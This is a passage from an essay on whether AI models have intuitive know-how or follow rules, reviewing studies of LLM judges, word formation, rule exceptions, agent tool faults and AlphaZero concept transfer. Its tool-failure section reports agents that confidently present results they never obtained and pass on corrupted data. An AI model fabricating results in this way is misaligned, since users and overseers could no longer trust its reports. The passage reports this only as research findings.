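| Agreement between two experts | How often each would be right |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 61% | 73% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

On these assumptions, a perfect judge would agree with a conference reviewer only 73 per cent of the time. A model might therefore match experts more often than they match each other and still fall short of a perfect judge, while a model with a modest score might be better than it looks. But reviewers may share a prejudice, which would make them agree more often without being right more often.

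In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between pairs of AI answers to medical questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. Clinicians also rated answers on separate criteria, including accuracy and whether the advice was harmful. The paper concludes that overall preference is a poor guide to safety. The explicit criteria caught safety problems that holistic judgement missed, perhaps because an answer that is appealing overall can still contain one dangerous recommendation.

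Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges' rankings of research proposals matched a human panel's ranking less closely than individual human reviewers' rankings did. GPT-4.1 gave scores close to the panel's average but put the proposals in a different order. This can easily happen when proposals are of similar quality. If the panel's scores are 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, a judge that gives 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 is never off by more than 0.2 but reverses the ranking.

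A model may do better if it learns from experts' choices instead of written criteria. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes training a small model on scientists' preferences between research ideas. The model gives each idea a score, and training adjusts it so that the difference between two scores predicts which idea the scientist preferred. In biology and social science, the trained models predicted preferences correctly 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on whether the question was about novelty, feasibility or the chance of success.

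The paper compares this with the 61 per cent agreement between conference reviewers, but the reviewers were judging finished submissions, while the models were predicting which ideas scientists would prefer. Still, the result shows that a network can learn part of scientists' taste from examples, without anyone defining good taste. Dreyfus thought people acquired taste in much the same way. A network trained like this on the clinicians' overall preferences would probably also learn their mistakes about safety.

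## Tests that could tell know-how from rule-following

A network that learns scientists' taste from their choices may have picked up rules for good taste that nobody has read, and a tester can't tell from its score whether it has. To find out, the tester needs cases where know-how and rule-following would lead to different behaviour, or a way to interfere with whatever guides the behaviour. Researchers have tried several such tests, though few had Dreyfus in mind.

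### Resemblance or rule?

An earlier example was a network that had seen only dark hardwood boards, which need pilot holes, and pale softwood boards, which don't. If it drills a piece of pine stained brown, it is going by colour, but "drill dark boards" is as much a rule as "drill hardwood". The test is more useful if the network has also seen a pale hardwood board, such as maple, that needs a hole. Colour alone then can't determine which boards to drill, because some pale boards need holes and others don't. The simplest rule that fits all three kinds of board is "drill hardwood", and a learner that uses it won't drill the stained pine.

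A learner that goes by overall resemblance will instead compare the pine with every board it has seen. Let the similarity between two boards be 1 if they match in wood and colour, and halve it for each difference:

| Training board | Right answer | Differs from stained pine in | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hardwood | Drill | Wood | 0.5 |
| Pale hardwood | Drill | Wood and colour | 0.25 |
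| Pale softwood | Don't drill | Colour | 0.5 |

The boards that needed holes have a total similarity of 0.75, and the one that didn't has 0.5. If the learner chooses in proportion to these totals, it will drill the pine 0.75/1.25, or 60 per cent, of the time.

If the dark hardwood board is left out of the training, the rule still gives the right answer. The resemblance learner then compares 0.25 with 0.5 and drills only a third of the time, so its accuracy rises from 40 per cent to 67 per cent even though it has less evidence.

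Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used this drop in accuracy to measure how much a network relies on resemblance. In one experiment, they trained a small network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then tested it on reviews of one kind, such as negative ones, that contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network got 84 per cent of the test reviews right. When half of the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones contained it, the network got 30.1 per cent right.

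Some of this drop occurred because a single word is much easier to learn than the sentiment of a review. But when the researchers trained larger networks on photographs of faces, they still found a drop after allowing for how easy each feature was to learn. One network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men rose from 60 to 75 per cent when they removed the photographs of blond women.

These older networks clearly did not use the simplest rule, but they may have used another. "Drill unless the board is both soft and pale" also fits the three training boards, and a network following it would drill the stained pine. It is also unclear what a network with know-how would do. The Dreyfus brothers thought networks respond similarly to similar inputs, which suggests a network would drill the pine. But they also thought experience changes which things look alike, and an experienced carpenter would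 see stained pine as pine. The test therefore distinguishes learners that rely on one feature from learners that rely on many, but Dreyfus's expert could give the same answer as the simplest rule.

### New words by rule or by analogy

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in English. Speakers turn adjectives into nouns by adding *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives ending in *-ish* take *-ness* and those ending in *-able* usually take *-ity*, but those ending in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability.

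They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simple programs trained on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's own training text. One program learned rules and how reliable each rule was. The other added up similarities to known words, much as in the table above. The two programs always agreed on words ending in *-able* and *-ish*, so those words could not show which program GPT-J was more like. Earlier studies of language models had mostly tested regular grammar, where the same problem arises.

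The irregular endings were more informative. The best version of the analogy program matched GPT-J's choice for 69 per cent of the *-ive* words and 70 per cent of the *-ous* words, while the best rule program matched it for 66 per cent of both. For "pepulative", for example, the rule program chose *-ity* because that is the more reliable ending after *-tive*. GPT-J chose "pepulativeness", probably because its training text contained "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

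The lead of three or four points is small, and for *-ive* it was not statistically significant. The version of the analogy program that had this lead counted every occurrence of a word. A version that counted each word once matched GPT-J less well than the rule programs did.

Hofmann and colleagues therefore added another test, using real words. They reasoned that if GPT-J forms nouns such as "selfishness" by rule, it does not need to store them, so it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. It was more confident about the common ones for every ending, even *-ish*, so they concluded that it handles none of the endings by rule. That conclusion is too strong, because a system can remember common words and still have a rule for new ones. A person who has often heard "selfishness" may be especially sure of it and also know that any new adjective in *-ish* takes *-ness*.

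GPT-J almost always chose *-ness* for the invented *-ish* words too. But with one of the 12 prompts, it chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although its training text contained no *-ity* nouns formed from *-ish* adjectives. An exact rule would not produce these words, but Smolensky's soft constraints might, because they can outweigh one another.

People seem to use analogy here as well. When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the version of the analogy program that counted each word once matched their choices best. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on only 44 per cent of *-ive* words and 40 per cent of *-ous* words, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

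In another test, people behaved more as if they had a rule than language models did. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught both groups an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. Its subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. Both groups then had to place the nouns in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___". People did about as well with these as with active sentences, although they had no way to know what the verb meant. All the models did worse in the passive. Some succeeded only when the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, which let them treat "blorked" like "drank" or "sipped".

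Fluent speakers are experts in Dreyfus's sense, and in this experiment they applied a general pattern to a verb that resembled nothing they knew. This counts against the view that expertise consists of special cases. Similar behaviour led Chomsky to attribute unstated rules to speakers. However, the researchers excluded 16 of the 56 people, mostly for not having learned the active sentences well enough. The people may also have treated the task as a puzzle, which can lead them to use rules that they don't use when talking. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models.

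Not all models rely on resemblance more than people do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini a game in which players see a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judge which others belong with them. People combine rules, such as "even numbers", with closeness, so that 11 seems to go with 10 better than 15 does. The statistical model that best fitted people's answers had a weight of 0.9 out of 1 on rules, while the one that best fitted o1-mini's had a weight of 1. GPT-4o and two other models showed no such clear pattern.

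The same network may generalise both by resemblance and by rule. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) cites a finding that transformers generalise by resemblance from examples in the prompt, but by rule from what training has stored in their weights. That finding can't hold for every task, because Hofmann and colleagues found signs of analogy in what GPT-J had stored in its weights.

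### When a rule should give way

Dreyfus thought that part of being an expert is knowing when to break the rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this in five experiments with 13 models. In one of their stories, a restaurant owner puts up a notice, "No Dogs Permitted", to stop unruly pets from disturbing people. Four kinds of customer then arrive:

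| Customer | Violates the wording | Violates the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| A man meeting colleagues for dinner | No | No |

People and models rated how strongly they agreed that each customer had broken the rule. A system that applied only the posted words would judge that the customer with the guide dog had broken it and the one with the monkey had not. Taking the rule's purpose into account would require a feel for the rule beyond its wording.

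Wording and purpose both affected every model's judgements, as they did people's. To check that the first four models weren't repeating published answers, the researchers wrote matching stories after the models' training data ended, and the result held. People relied on the wording slightly less in the new stories, which the researchers hadn't expected, and so did all four models. Newer, cheaper models also followed the human pattern when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the rating scale.

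This is good evidence that the models do more than match words, but it doesn't show that they judge without a rule. The researchers analysed the ratings as the sum of an effect of wording and an effect of purpose, with an adjustment for combining them. A system could use that formula as its rule, with fixed weights. The researchers also asked whether the customer *broke* the rule. Someone could answer yes for the blind man and still think that the restaurant should let him in, so the ratings don't directly measure who knows when to make an exception.

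The researchers drew on an earlier study of people that gives Dreyfus some support. When people had to answer within four seconds, the share who said the rule had been broken rose by about 48 percentage points if its wording was violated and by 39 if its purpose was violated. When they had to wait 15 seconds, the figures were 66 and 24. People therefore gave more weight to the purpose, and less to the wording, when they answered quickly than when they had time to deliberate. Dreyfus would have expected this of experts, but these people were not lawyers, and the researchers who ran the earlier study thought the delay let them suppress a moral reaction.

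Nunes and colleagues then told models that they had four seconds to answer, or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. Neither instruction changes how much computing a model does before it gives a one-number answer. The instructions did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but they did change those of the other two models in that experiment and all four in a later one. In two of the later models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, the answers shifted as people's do, which suggests that these models had learned how people behave under time pressure. Models trained on human writing may also imitate the signs of intuition in other tests of know-how.

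The researchers also tested five models whose amount of written reasoning could be adjusted. Three of them judged in much the same way at every setting, and the researchers concluded that models usually apply rules fluently, without needing to deliberate. Dreyfus described experts in similar terms, but a network could also apply a well-learned rule without deliberating. The researchers read a small sample of the reasoning, mostly from the open model GPT-OSS, and found that it tended to discuss the rule's wording even where only the purpose had been violated. Written reasoning is therefore no better a guide to how these models judge than Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was to how it added.

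Recognising that a guide dog is an exception, without a list of exceptions, is part of what Dreyfus meant by know-how. But the stories supply most of what he thought experts notice for themselves. They state the purpose of the rule and mention that the dog is well trained, so a novice could reason out the answer from those two facts. In a harder test, an agent would handle a restaurant's bookings under the same rule without being told the rule's purpose. One long message, mainly about allergies and parking, would mention that a guest is blind and will bring her dog. The agent would have to notice that this matters and either accept the booking or ask the manager. Even then, a single success would be weak evidence because guide dogs are a well-known exception, so the tester would need exceptions that nobody had written about.

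### Breaking an agent's tools

In the mouse experiment, a pointer that malfunctioned for a few seconds took up some of the players' attention. A tester could disrupt a software agent's tool in a similar way. Suppose an agent is fixing a program with a tool that replaces the line the agent selects in a file. For ten uses in the middle of the job, the tool replaces the line below instead, without reporting an error, and then works properly again. In a comparison run, which the mouse experiment lacked, the tool always works, but the bug becomes harder to fix at the same point.

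The tester would then measure how much of the agent's processing concerns the tool and how much concerns the bug. The tester could count steps in the agent's written reasoning or active features inside the network. The index that Alzayat and colleagues used for people in virtual reality would work here too. If 18 of 20 reasoning steps concern the bug and two concern the tool, the index is (18 − 2)/(18 + 2) = 0.8. If 12 concern the bug and eight concern the tool, the index falls to 0.2.

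If the agent uses the tool as Dreyfus's carpenter uses a hammer, the index should be high at first, fall while the tool misbehaves and recover afterwards. It should fall much less when only the bug gets harder. An agent that follows a fixed checklist, such as "inspect the file after every edit", should give the tool the same amount of processing throughout. But a program with the rule "if the file is not as expected, inspect the tool" would show the same shift as the carpenter, and programmers have written such rules for decades. The shift would be evidence that a working tool stays in the background, but not that the agent has no rules. Faults that no programmer anticipated and no training example covered would make a better test, because the agent would be less likely to have a ready-made rule for them.

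The nearest existing experiment is *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which ran 1,920 trials to compare runs with a single fault introduced at a chosen step against runs with no fault. Whether agents noticed the fault depended on whether the tool reported an error. Versions of the models trained to reason noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, and although they took more actions, they were no better overall at recovering. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how delivering the same error message in different ways changes what an agent does next, such as retrying, fixing the problem or stopping.

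Agents that miss a fault often carry on as normal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of runs with a fault. In 6 to 26 per cent, they confidently gave a result they had never obtained. They did this most when a tool returned only part of the data, and mostly admitted failure when the tool rejected the request outright. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 tasks that one model could normally do but failed after the researchers altered something. The model rarely questioned the altered material and often passed on corrupted information.

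Heidegger's carpenter discovers that a hammer is too heavy because the hammering goes badly, without needing an error message. An agent that learns of trouble only from error messages doesn't do this. Even if it never questions a tool, that doesn't show the tool is ready-to-hand, because the agent resembles someone who trusts a broken gauge.

Other tests focus on whether the agent finishes the job. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters tools in several ways and records the stage at which the agent first goes wrong, and *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests whether agents can replan. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews such work, including Hell or High Water, a 2025 benchmark that also tests replanning after outside failures. All these studies measure what agents do or report, not whether processing shifts from the task to the tool.

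Such a shift would show that agents and people have something in common in how they deal with tools, but not that the agent was aware of anything. For Dreyfus, readiness-to-hand is a matter of experience, which a count of reasoning steps can't reveal. A language model's attention weights can't reveal it either, since they share only a name with human attention. The fault used in the test would also have to produce no error message, because an error message puts words about the tool into the agent's input, and that alone would probably make its reasoning mention the tool more.

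### Changing a network from the inside

Finding a rule inside a system doesn't prove that the rule guides the system's behavior. The instructor pilots could state a scanning rule that their eyes did not follow. A network could likewise contain a rule that doesn't affect what it does.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

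The deeper layers may still hold a beginner's concepts in a form that the researchers' methods miss, so the findings do not establish that the network starts from those concepts and leaves them behind, as Dreyfus's learners do. Even a concept that the researchers can read with perfect accuracy might have no effect on the network's choice of move.

To test whether a rule guides behaviour, researchers have to change something and compare the result with what the rule predicts. Suppose they find a signal inside the drilling network that seems to represent the type of wood. They show the network a hardwood board and replace this signal with the one for softwood, leaving everything else alone. With the same similarities as before, the two kinds of learner should respond differently:

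| Board | Learner using "drill hardwood" | Learner using resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hardwood | Switches from drilling to not drilling | Chance of drilling falls from 86% to 60% |
| Pale hardwood | Switches from drilling to not drilling | Chance of drilling falls from 75% to 43% |

The rule predicts a complete reversal for every hardwood board. The resemblance learner changes by degrees and still drills the dark board more often than not. A tester could get the same answers by showing the network softwood boards of the same colours, but the internal swap adds evidence that this particular signal carries the information about wood and that the network uses it.

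Researchers usually learn more from replacing a signal in a network than from removing it. If a network plays chess badly after a component is removed, the component may have held a rule about undefended rooks, or it may have done something that all play depends on. Replacing the signal lets researchers make a more specific prediction, because the behaviour should change to what the rule requires for the new signal. Haiku passed a test like this when researchers replaced one of the features it uses to add digits and its answer changed as expected. Researchers should also make random changes of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

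Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because others may compensate for its loss, as the heuristics in Llama3-8B did. A system that relied on a single rule could likewise keep working if it had a second copy of the rule elsewhere. The strongest evidence that a rule guides a network is therefore a set of interventions that all have the effects the rule predicts, including no effect on cases it doesn't cover.

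Know-how without rules is harder to confirm, because if a network has it, no compact set of components will pass such a test. If researchers fail to find such a set, the network may have no rule, or they may have looked for the wrong one. This is a weakness in Dreyfus's position as much as in the method, because he described expertise largely by what it lacks, and no experiment can rule out every possible rule.

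Researchers can also change what a network learns from. Wilson and Frank describe a study in which Leong and Linzen altered the training text of small language models. How often a verb appeared in the passive explained some of the models' judgements about whether it could be passive. This method can show what a judgement depends on without inspecting the network's internals. But it can't show whether the network stored the examples, a rule or something in between, since changing the examples could change any of these.

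### Teaching from AlphaZero's examples

Dreyfus thought that experts learn things from cases that nobody could tell them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could learn from a machine this way. They looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that grandmasters might not have, then taught those ideas to grandmasters using only examples.

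Before AlphaZero moves, it explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and searched for a pattern of internal activity, v, that was stronger along the preferred one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are lists of numbers describing the network's activity at the same point in the better and worse continuations, v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers looked for patterns with few non-zero entries, and then for chess positions where the same pattern favoured AlphaZero's plan.

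They kept only patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from such positions and that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did. The weaker version learned faster from these positions than from a random selection of AlphaZero's games, so the positions had something in common that it could learn.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or explained the ideas. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

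| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless loss of time drew the pawn forward and weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. A novice who went by the value of the pieces would never make this trade. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles but, after studying their solutions, solved two of four new ones based on this idea.

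The examples should not have helped if what AlphaZero had learned was useful only as a stated rule, but if it was know-how, they could help even when nobody could say what they had in common. Schut and colleagues had trouble describing what the examples shared, and admitted that their descriptions might miss part of the ideas.

The improvement, from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, is encouraging but comes from only four people. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The solutions may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves than usual, though players at this level do that anyway. The study included a comparison with random positions for the weaker version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters, so it can't show whether the grandmasters learned these particular ideas or got used to AlphaZero's style.

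Even a larger improvement would not show that the grandmasters had learned without rules. Polanyi thought apprentices unconsciously pick up rules by watching a master, and a grandmaster might pick them up from puzzles in the same way. Each grandmaster studied only four solutions for each idea, which seems more like grasping a principle than slowly learning to distinguish thousands of situations, although these players had decades of experience to build on. The patterns inside AlphaZero were also fairly compact, because the researchers had searched for compact ones.

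Another experiment could help separate these possibilities. One group of strong players would study examples, a second would read the best description anyone could write, and a third would study random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players who learned from the examples would then try to explain in writing to a new group what they had learned. If the new group improved as much as its teachers had, the examples probably taught something people can state as a rule. If it didn't, the teachers might have know-how they can't put into words, or they might just be bad at explaining.
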